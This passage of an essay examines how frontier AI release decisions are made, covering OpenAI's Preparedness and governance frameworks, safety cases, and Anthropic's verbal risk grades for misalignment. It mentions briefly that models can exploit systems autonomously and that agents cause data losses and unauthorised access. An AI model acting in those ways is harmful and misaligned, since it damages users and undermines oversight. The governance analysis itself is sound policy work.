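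The standard for release remains a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how often those safeguards are allowed to fail.

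Judgement can still stop a release. The chair of the board committee testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could check the company's judgement, but they too would need to know what failure rate it considers acceptable.

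OpenAI would like these decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

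Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes a long argument of this general kind. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report's three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic formalised the argument most fully for misalignment. Its April update on Mythos Preview had a similar structure, starting with specific pathways to harm and then presenting evidence about the model's use, training and capabilities.

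Anthropic grades these risks in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the estimate for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the best task-based tests. A critic can examine each step of the argument behind a grade, but cannot calculate from "low" how many test sessions would be enough.

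A release rule stated in words rather than numbers can reasonably be defended for the largest harms. No feasible test could show that an agent will cause a catastrophe less than once in a century, and a precise figure would imply knowledge that nobody has. Such a rule is harder to defend for failures like data loss or unauthorised access, which developers can count. Anthropic already publishes observed rates for some of these failures, and it could also publish the rates at which it would withhold or withdraw a model.

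The law also provides a threshold for severe harm, but it specifies the size of the harm and not its probability. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under California's frontier AI act and the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Agent B's 200 data losses a day, at $1,000 each, would cost users $73 million a year, but no single incident would come near that threshold.
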